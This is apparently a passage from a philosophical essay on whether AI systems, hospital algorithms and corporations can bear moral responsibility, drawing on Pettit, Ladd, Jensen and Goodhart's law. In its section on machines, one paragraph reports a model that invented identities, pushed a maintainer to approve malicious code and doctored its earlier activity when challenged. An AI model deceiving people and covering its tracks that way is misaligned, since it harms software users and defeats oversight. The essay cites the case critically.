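A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure draws one. Suppose the hospital asks a model to choose between the two plans, and it gives "A" a probability of 0.8 and "B" a probability of 0.2. It will answer "B" about a fifth of the time. If an engineer sets the procedure to always take the most likely token, the model will answer "A" every time. She can also raise the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities. Raising it from 1 to 2 changes the odds of "A" from four to one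 to two to one, so the model will answer "B" about a third of the time. This doesn't change the model's calculations about the patients, so it would be odd to say that she had made it more willing to choose plan B.

Some newer systems write out several lines of reasoning and keep the most frequent answer. Keshet says they still do not choose, because they select by frequency, likelihood or an outside score and do not recognise one answer as better supported.

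Keshet is right that randomness is not choice. But it is still an open question whether a model with sampling turned off makes choices, because Keshet accepts that a free agent's acts may be fully determined. The case against language models therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise.

Keshet defends that premise by arguing that rewarding a model for predicting the next token teaches it statistical patterns but gives it no direct contact with the things that words refer to. Models that also process images still rely heavily on text and often describe things that are not there. However, the reward used in training need not be what the trained system pursues, and a system might have to represent something about dogs to predict sentences about them. Keshet also writes that developers do not use sampling in training, but in reinforcement learning they adjust a model according to how well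 the answers it generates score. Keshet could reply that the score still comes from outside the model.

There is also some evidence that models can report on themselves. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's processing and checked whether this affected the model's reports about its own state. Sometimes it did, though very unreliably. In other studies, models trained to behave in a certain way could describe that tendency when asked. Reporting a tendency is far from taking responsibility for an action, but these results make it harder to claim that a model's outputs involve no self-reference at all.

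Fenoglio thinks that no result of this kind could show that a model bears commitments. To bear a commitment is to have a position in a practice where other people can challenge and sanction you, and you suffer the consequences. Greater capability alone would not give a model that position. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could do so.

### What a functionalist would reject

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its role, which consists of its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. On this view, anything organised in the right way can have beliefs, whether it is made of neurons or circuits. Functionalists could accept Keshet's first and third premises. Whether they accept the second depends on what "intrinsic" means. If a state has intrinsic meaning for a system whenever it guides the system's perception, reasoning and action in the right way,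 they can accept the second premise and treat the fourth as an open question about how models work inside. They will reject the second premise if intrinsic meaning requires something beyond any such role.

In an appendix, Keshet replies that a system could match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. But many functionalists already agree, because they care about the system's internal organisation. A vast table of stored replies could give the same answers as a person without having anything like a person's beliefs. Keshet needs to explain why the right internal organisation would still be insufficient, but mostly repeats that it would be.

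Keshet replies to Daniel Dennett that treating a system as if it had beliefs may help us predict it but does not give it beliefs. List, who treats the success of such explanations as evidence of agency, could accept this and ask what better evidence Keshet has in mind.

The appendix also considers the fact that models can produce sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet replies that a model may produce a firm claim in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, and a defence of breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. Many people are also inconsistent about promises, so only the inability to reconcile the statements would set the model apart. Showing the model both statements could test this, but Keshet reports no such test.

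### Punishing a machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, asks who would be responsible if a weapon that selects its own targets committed a war crime, and considers the machine as one candidate. Sparrow argues that blaming someone implies that punishing them would be appropriate, so we can hold a machine responsible only if we can make sense of punishing it.

We could fine the machine, lock it up, damage it or destroy it. Sparrow thinks none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered and its suffering mattered to us morally. If we later discovered that the machine was innocent, we would have to feel that we had wronged it and owed it compensation. But such a machine would be what Sparrow calls a full "moral person", and sending it to war would no longer avoid casualties.

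This argument applies to accountability but not to answerability, since the dead patient's family could ask a machine to justify its decision even if they couldn't punish it. It also assumes that punishment has to hurt. Schlick and Smart, who value blame and punishment for their effects on conduct, could accept as punishment anything that made the machine behave better. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues similarly that human guilt is partly a mechanism for correcting errors and that robots could use a version of it.

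The hospital's second program, which adjusts the weights every month to reduce complaints, already corrects errors in this sense. Nobody would call its adjustments guilt, because it would react the same way to complaints about cold tea. A closer substitute for guilt would at least have to distinguish wronging people from displeasing them.

### Moral agents without minds

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) defend what they call "mind-less morality". On their account, an agent responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether something meets these conditions depends on the *level of abstraction*, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to consider. They then treat morality as a threshold, so that an agent is good if all its actions respect it and evil if any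 of them violates it.

The hospital's original program is not an agent on this account because its rule never changes. The combined system, with its monthly adjustments, looks like one to a doctor who sees only which patients get beds, but an engineer who reads the code of both programs sees a single fixed rule. If the hospital set the threshold at never overriding a refusal, one override would make the system evil, no matter how little it understood.

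Véliz rejects this view, but she agrees with Floridi and Sanders on the question that matters to the family. Floridi and Sanders hold that a moral agent need not be responsible for what it does, and that we do not blame artificial agents even when we can rightly call them sources of evil. Véliz objects that calling something a moral agent already implies that it can deserve praise or blame. Much of this dispute is about the term "moral agent". Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, suggests calling artificial agents *moral factors* instead. A car that flashes a warning until its driver fastens the seat belt is a moral factor because it affects how people behave, and the hospital's program clearly is one too.

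Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, think philosophers should stop asking what makes a machine a moral agent and ask instead how far people ought to include machines in practices, such as assigning responsibility, that normally involve only moral agents. They doubt that consciousness is as important as many philosophers assume, because a machine might have the relevant abilities, such as rational decision-making, without it. They also point out that we can't observe other people's feelings directly and credit them with an inner life because of how they behave, so we could treat a machine that behaved the same way as if it had one. They would rather include some machines by mistake than wrongly exclude a real moral agent.

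That mistake could do harm. Véliz warns that if people blame algorithms, those who design and use them may escape blame and become more careless. If the family directed their anger at the revising machine, for instance, the administrator who bought it might never have to explain the purchase. Behdadi and Munthe can take this into account, since they want philosophers to discuss such practical considerations. But the older question remains under their approach, because whether the hospital should let people blame the machine depends partly on whether blame could mean anything to it.

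They also describe a *demarcation problem*. A test strict enough to exclude every machine may also exclude some people who should count, while one that includes all those people may let in some machines. Unusually, nearly everyone passes Véliz's test, but this is because it sets only a minimum. She holds that sentience is necessary for moral agency but does not claim that it is sufficient.

### Companies that feel nothing

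People also blame companies, and a company has no nervous system. If only beings with feelings can be responsible, either we are wrong to blame companies or companies have feelings of some kind.

Amy Sepinwall, a professor at the Wharton School, thinks we are wrong to blame companies. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation* reports her argument that we can blame only those who can experience guilt, and that companies cannot because they have no feelings. She does not mean to excuse corporate wrongdoing. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, takes a middle position. He holds that companies can do blameworthy things even though they lack the capacities needed to be targets of angry blame, and he thinks this is not paradoxical once we recognise more than one kind of responsibility.

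Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, are more willing to credit companies with guilt. According to LeBar (2019), they think a full moral agent must be able to act freely, to recognise and act on moral considerations, and to have reactive attitudes such as guilt and indignation. The company itself has to meet these requirements, so it isn't enough that some employees are ashamed. Others have used functionalist reasoning to argue that companies have beliefs and intentions, and Björnsson and Hess apply it to guilt. On this approach, a company has guilt in the relevant sense if it has a state that does what guilt does in a person. Rich (2016), in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, also argues that corporations are emotional entities.

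Suppose the hospital discovers that it has overridden a patient's refusal. It admits to the family that it wronged the patient, pays compensation before anyone sues, and changes its procedures even though this costs it money. It would do none of this if the patient had died despite good care. This response is much closer to guilt than the monthly adjustments are. Sepinwall could still say that nothing in the hospital feels pain except the people who work there.

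The people who run a company can feel, and Véliz might reply that they supply the understanding the company lacks. This would explain why it makes sense to blame a hospital but not its program, which has no members. Björnsson and Hess could not rely on that explanation, though, because they require the guilt to be the company's own. If a functional equivalent of guilt is enough for a company, a machine could in principle have that equivalent too.

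### What revising its values would add

If feeling is necessary for responsibility, the revising machine is no more responsible than the fixed program. It might make better decisions and give the family better explanations, but the family would have no more reason to blame it. The utilitarian doctor also decides everything by a single quantity, but she meets Véliz's condition because she knows what it is like to be hurt.

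The ability to question one's values could still matter among beings that feel. Sparrow discusses child soldiers, who can suffer but whom it would be wrong to punish, because they do not fully understand what they are doing. A dog can suffer too, and nobody thinks it could answer for its values. Responsibility may therefore require both feeling and something like Taylor's strong evaluation.

The two requirements may be connected. On Taylor's account, someone who questions her deepest values goes back to an unclear sense of what matters. If that sense consists partly of feelings, a machine without them would have nothing to go back to. It could replace 0.7 with 0.5 after hearing the nurse's objection, but Véliz would say that it had no values to revise.

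A functionalist would judge the machine by how it produces its responses to the nurse. If it changes its priorities because it recognises that she is right, and would have kept them if she had been wrong, she has a reason to treat it differently from the old program. She would then have to find out whether it works this way or has only learned to give the replies people expect.

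## Whether an organisation run by a metric can be responsible

Philosophers argued about organisations that pursue a fixed goal long before hospitals had allocation programs. John Ladd's *Morality and the Ideal of Rationality in Formal Organizations* (1970) examines an ideal of rational decision-making from management theory. Under this ideal, an official decision belongs to the organisation, not to the manager who makes it, and is by definition a means to the organisation's set goals. A manager who decides a question at work by her conscience is therefore not making an official decision.

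In an organisation run by a metric, moral considerations can enter official decisions only as limiting facts, such as what the law forbids or what customers will put up with. Imagine a ventilator manufacturer that lets its staff give only profit as a reason for a decision. An engineer discovers that a valve sometimes sticks and that a few patients will probably die as a result. Replacing the valves would cost £4 million, but the firm's lawyers expect that leaving them in place would cost £3 million in compensation and lost sales, so the firm keeps selling the ventilators. The patients' deaths affect the decision only as part of the £3 million. If a new law raised that figure to £5 million, the firm would replace the valves, but only because it was cheaper.

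Ladd concluded that an organisation, like a machine, cannot have moral obligations. He added that it cannot have moral rights either, so we need have no moral scruples about coercing it. He thought the ideal was incompatible with ordinary morality and that this conflict was one source of alienation in industrial society, so he was not defending business.

His argument closely resembles the one about optimisers. The firm's goal corresponds to the hospital program's objective function, and the limiting facts resemble what engineers call constraints, such as a rule that a program maximising profit must never choose an illegal option. Nothing in either procedure could show that the goal was not worth pursuing.

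The weakness of Ladd's argument is that it rests on a definition. If a board replaces the valves because it thinks endangering patients is wrong, Ladd can say that the decision was not official, but then no evidence about how boards behave could count against his argument. *Business and games* (1992) objects that his analysis leaves us unable to say that a business is acting badly or that its goals are irrational. Ladd could answer that we can still condemn a company as we would a dangerous machine. The objection about goals is harder for him to answer, because directors sometimes argue about what their company is for, and when they do, they are not choosing a means to a goal already settled.

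### Intention, conscience and policy

Peter French defended the opposite view in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). According to Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), French held that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisational flow chart and decision-making rules. This structure combines what individuals do and intend into a decision of the corporation. Three executives at the ventilator firm might approve continued sales because one trusts the lawyers, one wants a promotion and one is in a hurry to leave. The firm's own reason is that continuing costs less, because that is the reason that counts under its policies.

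French explains well how companies can intend things, but intending is not enough for moral responsibility. Thomas Donaldson, in *Corporations and Morality* (1982), gives the examples of a cat that intends to catch a mouse and a computer that puts names in alphabetical order. We can describe both as acting intentionally, yet nobody thinks either is a moral agent. The ventilator firm has a flow chart and rules, so on French's account it intends to keep selling, but Ladd could accept that and still compare the firm to a machine.

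In *Can a Corporation Have a Conscience?* (1982), Kenneth Goodpaster and John Matthews discuss Weston, chief executive of the Southern Steel Corporation. As a private citizen, he worked for black housing, education and small businesses, and tried to desegregate the local government and the all-white police force. His company removed barriers to equal job opportunity inside its plants, but he refused to use its economic power to press banks, suppliers and local government on civil rights. Goodpaster and Matthews reject the idea that someone should be morally responsible in private life and amoral in business.

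Goodpaster and Matthews divide a person's moral responsibility into rationality, which includes thinking through alternatives and consequences, and respect, which means treating other people as more than means to one's ends. They argue that companies can show both, for example by monitoring how their products affect people's health. Goodpaster later called this approach the Moral Projection Principle. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* explains the principle as treating an organisation as able to deliberate, make decisions and hold moral values.

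The ventilator firm is quite rational. It monitors the valve closely to estimate the claims, but its rules leave no room for respect. Goodpaster and Matthews therefore show what a company with a conscience would be like, but not that every company has one. It is also unclear whose conscience failed at Southern Steel, because the refusal to press the banks may have been Weston's alone.

Donaldson's own conditions are more useful because some companies could meet them and others would fail. A company must be able to use moral reasons when it makes decisions, and its decision-making must control its policies and rules as well as its individual acts. The ventilator firm fails the first condition. The second matters because a company might handle each complaint considerately while keeping the sales targets that caused the complaints. A company that meets both conditions can recognise a fault in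 the standard it uses, just as the utilitarian doctor can understand an objection to her theory.

### A view that most members reject

Philip Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) sets out the three conditions that Dai applies to AI: a choice with something of value at stake, the ability to judge the options, and the ability to act on that judgement. An agent that completely lacks either ability is exempt from blame, while one that has both but finds either hard to use may have an excuse.

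Companies constantly face choices that matter, so they meet the first condition. The second requires a judgement that belongs to the company. Pettit uses a puzzle called the *discursive dilemma* to argue that this judgement is not simply whatever most of the company's members think.

Suppose a second company, the open firm, makes the same ventilator with the same bad valve as the first company, the profit firm. The open firm's staff can raise any reason they like, and its board can reconsider what the company is for. Its three directors agree that it should keep selling the ventilator if and only if the fault is rare and nurses can spot it in time, but they disagree about the facts.

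| Director | Is the fault rare? | Can nurses spot it in time? | Keep selling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brown | Yes | No | No |
| Clark | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each premise has majority support, but most directors reject the conclusion that follows from the two together. The majority's judgments are therefore inconsistent, even though each director's own judgments are consistent.

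The board could vote only on the conclusion and stop selling. But if a hospital then asked whether the fault was common and whether nurses were missing it, a majority of the board would answer no to each question. Alternatively, the board could vote on the premises and accept what follows. The firm would then conclude that it should keep selling, although two of its three directors think it should stop.

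In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When questions are linked in this way, no procedure can do all of the following: allow members any consistent set of opinions, give every member equal weight, decide every question by the same rule using only the votes on that question, and always produce complete and consistent answers.

Boards often take up such questions months apart. The directors might agree in January that the fault is rare, announce in March that nurses can spot it, and vote in June to stop selling. The June vote conflicts with the two earlier decisions taken together, so the directors must either overrule it or reverse one of them, and hospitals that relied on the March announcement will want to know which. Pettit concludes that a group has to keep its commitments consistent over time, as a person does, and so cannot always follow the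 majority of its members. One way to do this is to take provisional votes, look for conflicts and then discuss which answer to give up.

This shows that a group's view can differ from what most of its members think, but not that the group can evaluate its view. A spreadsheet could apply the rule that the conclusion always follows from the premises. The directors do more than that if they discuss which commitment to give up and ask which one is mistaken, not only which is easiest to drop.

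### The two firms

The open firm meets Pettit's conditions. Its engineer can tell the board that it is wrong to let patients die without warning the hospitals, the board can adopt this as the firm's view, and staff can then stop the shipments. The firm and its staff can both have control over what happens. Pettit defends this with an analogy in which water boils in a closed flask until the glass cracks. A particular molecule breaks the glass, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, a particular clerk cancels the shipments, but the board's decision ensured that somebody would cancel them.

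The profit firm has trouble meeting the second condition. Its engineer may be horrified by the deaths, but the rules give her no way to put that judgement before the firm. It seems to follow that the firm is exempt from blame, and that any company could gain the same exemption by adopting narrow enough rules. List and Pettit saw this danger, and argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that letting people incorporate a group that cannot judge its own options would be a serious design fault from society's point of view. This is good advice for lawmakers, but it doesn't help with a firm that already exists.

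A better test is who can change the rules. If the board or the shareholders can amend them, the profit firm as a whole can reconsider its goal even though its engineer cannot. The firm is then like a hospital committee that votes for 0.7 because its members want to go home, since both can consider what they are doing but do not. A company can therefore be responsible for harm it does in pursuit of a metric even if it has never considered anything else.

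The power to amend the rules has to be usable in practice. If a firm's ten thousand shareholders have no way to confer, a clause allowing them to vote may do little to make the firm capable of judgement. If the founders made the profit rule impossible to amend, the firm is much closer to the hospital's program, and we would do better to blame the founders and the people who keep the firm running.

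### Whether only the members are responsible

Individualists think we should always blame an organisation's members. Fourie describes Manuel Velasquez's objection that actions originate in a corporation's members, and that the corporation merely carries out their intentions, though it also shapes them. Velasquez later added that individuals literally have intentions because each has a conscious mind. In his view, we can speak of a group only *as if* it had intentions, either because it resembles a person or because somebody, such as a lawmaker, has declared that we should treat it as one. H. D. Lewis had argued shortly after the Second World War that respecting individual dignity requires recognising that only individuals act and answer for what they do.

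List defends a realist view of groups. Fourie reports that List's 2021 paper on group agency and AI argues that the social sciences could not make sense of what firms, courts and states do without treating them as goal-directed agents. Velasquez could reply that this shows only how useful the as-if description is. But he cannot rely merely on the fact that a firm consists of other things, because a person does too. In his paper on free will, List quotes Dennett's remark that a person is an assemblage of about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. Velasquez has to argue that consciousness makes the difference, which returns us to the dispute over whether a company could feel guilt.

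There is also a practical reason to hold groups responsible. If we blame only their members, the total blame may be too little for some harms. Suppose the open firm's directors decide that continued sales also require a third premise, that hospitals have no safer machine to buy. Adams rejects it, while Brown and Clark accept it.

| Director | Is the fault rare? | Can nurses spot it? | Is there no safer machine? | Keep selling? |
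|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Brown | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Clark | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each premise passes by two votes to one, but none of the three directors thinks the firm should keep selling. If the board follows its votes on the premises, the firm keeps selling. When a patient dies, his family will find that all three directors answered every question honestly and thought sales should stop. Pettit would hold the firm responsible, along with any members who were at fault.

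An individualist can answer that the directors could all see the result and they let it stand. They had adopted the procedure, and any of them could have asked to reopen the discussion. Each premise passed by a single vote, so any director could also have stopped the sales by voting against a premise he or she believed. With only three directors, then, the shortfall is smaller than it looks. The answer is weaker for a company with thousands of employees, where a different department settles each premise and nobody sees the whole table.

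*The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* rejects this kind of reasoning altogether. It argues that holding corporations morally responsible achieves nothing desirable that we couldn't achieve without it, and that it conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society. A worry like Lewis's applies here, since punishing the ventilator firm may put a cleaner out of work. But that is an objection only to some punishments, and the family could hold the firm responsible by demanding an explanation, an apology and a new valve, none of which implies that the cleaner did anything wrong.

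### Blame as a way of making a group responsible

Pettit also gives a developmental argument for holding groups responsible. Parents often treat teenagers as responsible before they fully are, partly in the hope that they will become so. They might leave a son in charge of the house for a weekend and blame him if a window gets broken. Pettit thinks we can treat groups in the same way. If people blame a firm for decisions it had no proper means of judging, its members have a reason to create those means. He extends the idea to loosely organised groups, which might organise themselves in response to blame.

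The profit firm is a good candidate for becoming responsible through being blamed, because it employs people who already understand why the deaths matter. It lacks a rule that lets them say so at a meeting. Parents can't make a toddler responsible by blaming her for a broken window, because she doesn't yet understand enough for the blame to have that effect.

A fine that raised the cost of leaving the valves in place from £3 million to £5 million would get them replaced, but it would not improve the firm's judgement. Pettit's argument requires blame to do more than a fine, by leading the board to consider the danger to patients even when no fine is likely. The comparison with parents makes this plausible, but it is not evidence about companies, which may respond to public blame by improving their publicity instead.

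Caulfield and Laufer (2019) complain that scholars too often use corporate moral agency for ideological ends and avoid engaging seriously with the question. Pettit's developmental argument is open to part of this complaint, since the usefulness of blaming a firm would not show that the firm deserved blame at the time. But he gives separate conditions for deserving blame, and he recommends holding groups responsible as a way of getting them to meet those conditions. Caulfield and Laufer also think that the search for corporate personhood has made the criminal law reluctant to act against serious corporate wrongdoing. If they are right, prosecutors should not wait for philosophers to agree on whether the ventilator firm can be morally responsible.

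### From companies to machines

List's 2021 paper, *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that companies and AI systems raise similar problems because both can be goal-directed agents without being human. He tentatively concludes that some AI systems, like some organisations, could be responsible moral agents. He also suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if someone else has agreed to accept liability.

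The comparison with companies helps to answer the claim that only a human being could be responsible. It gives less support to the idea that a machine could acquire the relevant abilities in the way a company does. The profit firm can gain moral judgement by letting its engineer speak, but the hospital's program has nobody inside it to consult. If the family blame the program, only the staff can respond, so blame may well make the hospital more responsible without making the program any more so.

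A system that learns is a harder case, since developers can train it on people's criticisms. Training could in principle make it better at recognising reasons, as Pettit hopes blame will do for companies, but it could also teach the system to avoid getting caught. Fourie cites a report by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, which invented several identities during a cyber-security test and tried to get a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Better behaviour under criticism is therefore poor evidence of better judgement, though this case does not prove that training on criticism would fail, since teenagers and companies hide things too.

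Pettit's later work suggests a further test. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, he argues that conversable agents are fit subjects of responsibility, and that corporations qualify because they are conversable. Being conversable means more than being able to hold a conversation, which chatbots can do easily. When the open firm announced in March that nurses could spot the fault, it limited what it could consistently do in June, and hospitals could hold it to what it had said. A machine would need a similar connection between its statements and its later actions, and would have to be able to withdraw a statement because it had found the statement to be wrong.

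Lawmakers could give AI systems some legal standing without settling whether those systems are moral agents. Fourie separates legal agency from moral agency and points out that the law already treats corporations as agents, while philosophers dispute whether corporations are moral agents. Children also have legal rights long before they can make most contracts.

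## Whether a single measure makes people easier to hold to account

The owners of the ventilator firm that accepts only profit as a reason might prefer it to the open firm, even though it may look like the worse of the two. At the end of the year they can look up the profit and see whether the manager did what they hired her to do. The open firm's manager can explain a bad year by saying that she was looking after the staff or being careful about safety, and the owners may have no way to show that she wasn't.

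### One objective or none

The economist Michael Jensen is the best-known defender of the owners' view. Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, And The Corporate Objective Function*, argues that nobody can maximise two things at once unless the two always rise and fall together. If a board tells a manager to maximise profit, market share and staff welfare, she has no way to choose between them when they conflict, so the board has in effect given her no objective.

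Jensen criticised stakeholder theory, which holds that managers should serve everyone with a stake in the company, including employees, customers and neighbours as well as shareholders. The theory gives no rule for how much of one group's interests to give up for another's, so managers follow their own preferences and nobody can measure how well they have done. Jensen wanted managers to maximise the company's total market value over the long run, not this quarter's profit. He thought a company that treated its customers or staff badly would usually lose value in the end.

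Jensen had the same complaint about the Balanced Scorecard, a management tool that reports several measures side by side. Managers can use it to learn what makes a company valuable, but he thinks owners should not use it to judge or pay them, because it gives no single score that separates good performance from bad.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a hospital tells a manager to improve survival, waiting times and costs, and each is equally likely to improve or worsen each year, whatever she does. If the three move independently, at least one will improve by luck in seven years out of eight (1 − ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅞), and she can say it was the one that mattered. If she had a single measure, it would improve by luck in only half the years.

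However, the argument applies only when the trade-off is left unspecified. The hospital's program weights both survival and fairness, and still produces a single score that anyone can check. A board could likewise announce in January that a point of staff welfare is worth £50,000 of profit and judge the manager by the total in December. To show that market value is a better objective than such a total, Jensen must also claim that society is generally better off when companies maximise their value and governments deal with monopoly and pollution.

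### Executives who serve everyone

In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, declared that its members would deliver value to all their stakeholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) argue in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* that such promises would do stakeholders more harm than good. Executives have strong incentives not to protect employees or customers beyond what helps shareholders, so the promises will change little. They may also make executives harder to remove and lead the public to expect voluntary improvements, which would delay laws that could bring real protection.

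In a newspaper article, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) describe how corporate leaders and their advisers use stakeholders' interests as an excuse when they ask big investors to defer to management, to be less open to activist shareholders when a company does badly, and to accept arrangements that shield managers from shareholders.

This is a good reason to distrust an executive who mentions the community only when profits fall, but it doesn't show that concern for the community is always a pretext. An executive can also use a single number as an excuse, by saying that the owners left her no choice. Bebchuk and Tallarita's point about incentives also depends on who can reward and dismiss executives. If employees elected half the board, executives might have good reason to protect them.

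### Directors who must balance

Since 2013, Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has offered a legal form that does roughly what Jensen warned against. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance three things, to which the law assigns no weights: the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter.

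Few people can enforce this duty. The directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people the company is meant to benefit. Only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less, can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Even they will lose if the directors' decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The company must report to shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. But the directors choose the standards for measuring this, and they need not publish the results unless the charter or bylaws require it.

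A court tested these rules in July 2026 in a case about MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that helps international students pay for their education. According to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a law firm's summary, the company was short of cash, and two lenders that owned about a quarter of its shares offered it money in return for the right to convert its debt into shares. They would pay $2.25 a share, whereas investors had paid $15.50 in 2021. Converting the debt would have given the lenders about 85 per cent of the shares. Other shareholders sued the three directors who had approved the deal, arguing that they had not searched hard enough for a better one.

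When the directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control of it, courts apply the *Revlon* standard and ask whether the directors followed a process reasonably designed to get the best available price. The judge, Nathan Cook, held that this standard cannot apply to directors whom the law requires to balance price against other things. He left open whether some modified form of close scrutiny might apply, and dismissed the case. The shareholders had conceded that the directors were disinterested. They had criticised only the search for a better price, and had not alleged that the directors failed to inform themselves about the students or anyone else.

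The result partly supports Jensen. If price had been the only test, the court would have had a definite standard for examining the search. But judges rarely examine directors that closely in ordinary companies either. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) likens the protection in the MPower case to the business judgment rule, under which courts usually defer to directors who are informed and have no personal interest in a decision. The students' inability to sue over the balance was also unrelated to the number of interests the directors had to weigh, since Delaware could give students that right and keep all three interests on the list.

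### Answering to the owners and answering to the family

Economists call someone who acts on another's behalf an *agent* and the person she acts for her *principal*. A manager is answerable to her principal for results when the principal can ask for the figures and reward or dismiss her based on them. This is narrower than answerability in Smith's sense, which concerns her reasons for what she did. People who don't employ her may also be entitled to ask for those reasons.

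If the manager leaves the sticking valves in place, profit is £1 million higher than if she replaces them. The owners have no complaint about that result, but a patient's family has a very serious one. If she replaces the valves, she has to explain the lower profit to the owners and has nothing to explain to the family. Measuring only profit shows which decision served the owners better, but not which decision was wrong.

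Jensen's argument is sensible as an account of the manager's duty to the owners, and he would add that owners who can't measure their managers will soon have managers who please themselves. But it doesn't follow that a manager with many values can find a moral excuse for anything. We judge doctors' decisions without a single score, by reading the notes and asking whether a competent colleague could have done the same. People can also be held to the reasons they give. If the open firm's manager says she kept prices low because poor hospitals need ventilators, and then triples the price when a rival closes, anyone can point out that the increase contradicts her stated reason.

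The manager of a firm that pursues only profit is harder to hold to account. She gives the same true reason for every decision, and she can add that she didn't choose it. Ladd held that a manager in her position who followed her conscience would no longer be making an official decision. The owners might accept that explanation, but a patient's family probably would not.

### When a measure becomes a target

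A single measure may not even serve the owners. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put *Goodhart's law* in its familiar form, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. For example, short waiting times are usually a sign of a well-run clinic. But if the clinic's funding depends on them, the receptionist can shorten the recorded wait by starting the clock when the patient sits down instead of when she arrives. The recorded wait is then no longer a good guide to how the clinic is run.

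A measure can also do damage when nobody tampers with it. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Imagine a banker who works eight hours a day. She opens one account for each hour she spends selling, and her employer can count these accounts. She spends the other hours finding out what customers need, which nobody can count. Customers close accounts sold without advice, and advice without selling earns nothing, so suppose that a day's work is worth £10 times the hours of selling times the hours of advice to the bank. The bank offers her £5 for each account.

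| Hours selling | Hours advising | Her bonus | Value to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | £20 | £160 |
| 6 | 2 | £30 | £120 |
| 8 | 0 | £40 | £0 |

On a fixed salary she has no reason to favour either task, so she divides the day evenly, as the bank would like. With the bonus, every hour she moves from advice to selling earns her another £5, so she stops giving advice. Her manager sees the number of accounts double and may conclude that she has become twice as good at her job.

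This can happen even if she cares about her customers. Suppose she would need £3 to make up for the discomfort of skipping an hour of advice. A bonus of £2 an account would then leave her day unchanged, while a bonus of £5 would make it worthwhile to skip all four hours. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task can't be measured, paying a fixed salary may be better, even if the employer could reward the other task precisely. Another remedy is to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

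The model explains why she neglects her customers, but she has the whole working day to decide otherwise, and a £20 bonus is a weak excuse. The model also shows that whoever set the bonus was at fault, because he could have worked out in advance what she would probably do.

### Caring about the number itself

The banker in the table still knows what advice is for and neglects it for the money, whereas the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is concerned with people who forget what they were trying to achieve. *Value Capture* describes how someone with rich or still developing values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts making decisions by the simplified version instead. For example, a woman buys a step counter because she wants to be healthy, and a year later she is pacing round her kitchen at midnight on a sore ankle to reach ten thousand steps. Nguyen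 objects that she has taken her idea of what matters in her life from an institution or a device instead of working it out herself, and that a value designed to suit everybody may fit her badly.

A captured banker thinks that being a good banker means opening more accounts. On Frankfurt's theory, this makes her more responsible than a banker who sells for the bonus, because she wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the number of accounts she opens. The implication of Taylor's theory is less clear. If our words partly shape our motives, as he thinks, someone who has described her work in terms of targets for ten years may find it hard to see that anything is missing.

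Suppose both bankers sell a third savings account to an old man who doesn't need one. The first seems worse at the moment of the sale because she knows she is taking advantage of him, while the second sincerely thinks she has done well. But if the old man comes back and asks why he has three accounts, the second banker can understand the question. She probably ignored similar questions before she began judging her work by the number. Value capture therefore rarely excuses people altogether. We may blame her less for the particular sale and more for having stopped paying attention, and part of the blame may belong to those who showed her the number every morning.

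### The Wells Fargo accounts

Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, had a strategy of selling more products to its existing customers, which it called cross-selling. From at least 2000 until 2016, it published a *cross-sell metric*, the number of accounts and products per household among its retail customers, and presented the rise in this figure to investors as proof that the strategy was working. In the *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* it signed with the Department of Justice in February 2020, the bank admitted what had happened in its branches.

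Wells Fargo told investors that it sold people only what they needed. Managers in its Community Bank division, which ran the branches, set sales goals that rose nearly every year until 2013. According to the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which its independent directors commissioned, the division's leaders often expected only half of the regions to meet these goals. Managers ranked branches and districts against each other, and some phoned their staff several times a day for the latest figures. Each year's goal also started from the previous year's sales, including accounts that nobody used, so staff had to open still more accounts to show growth.

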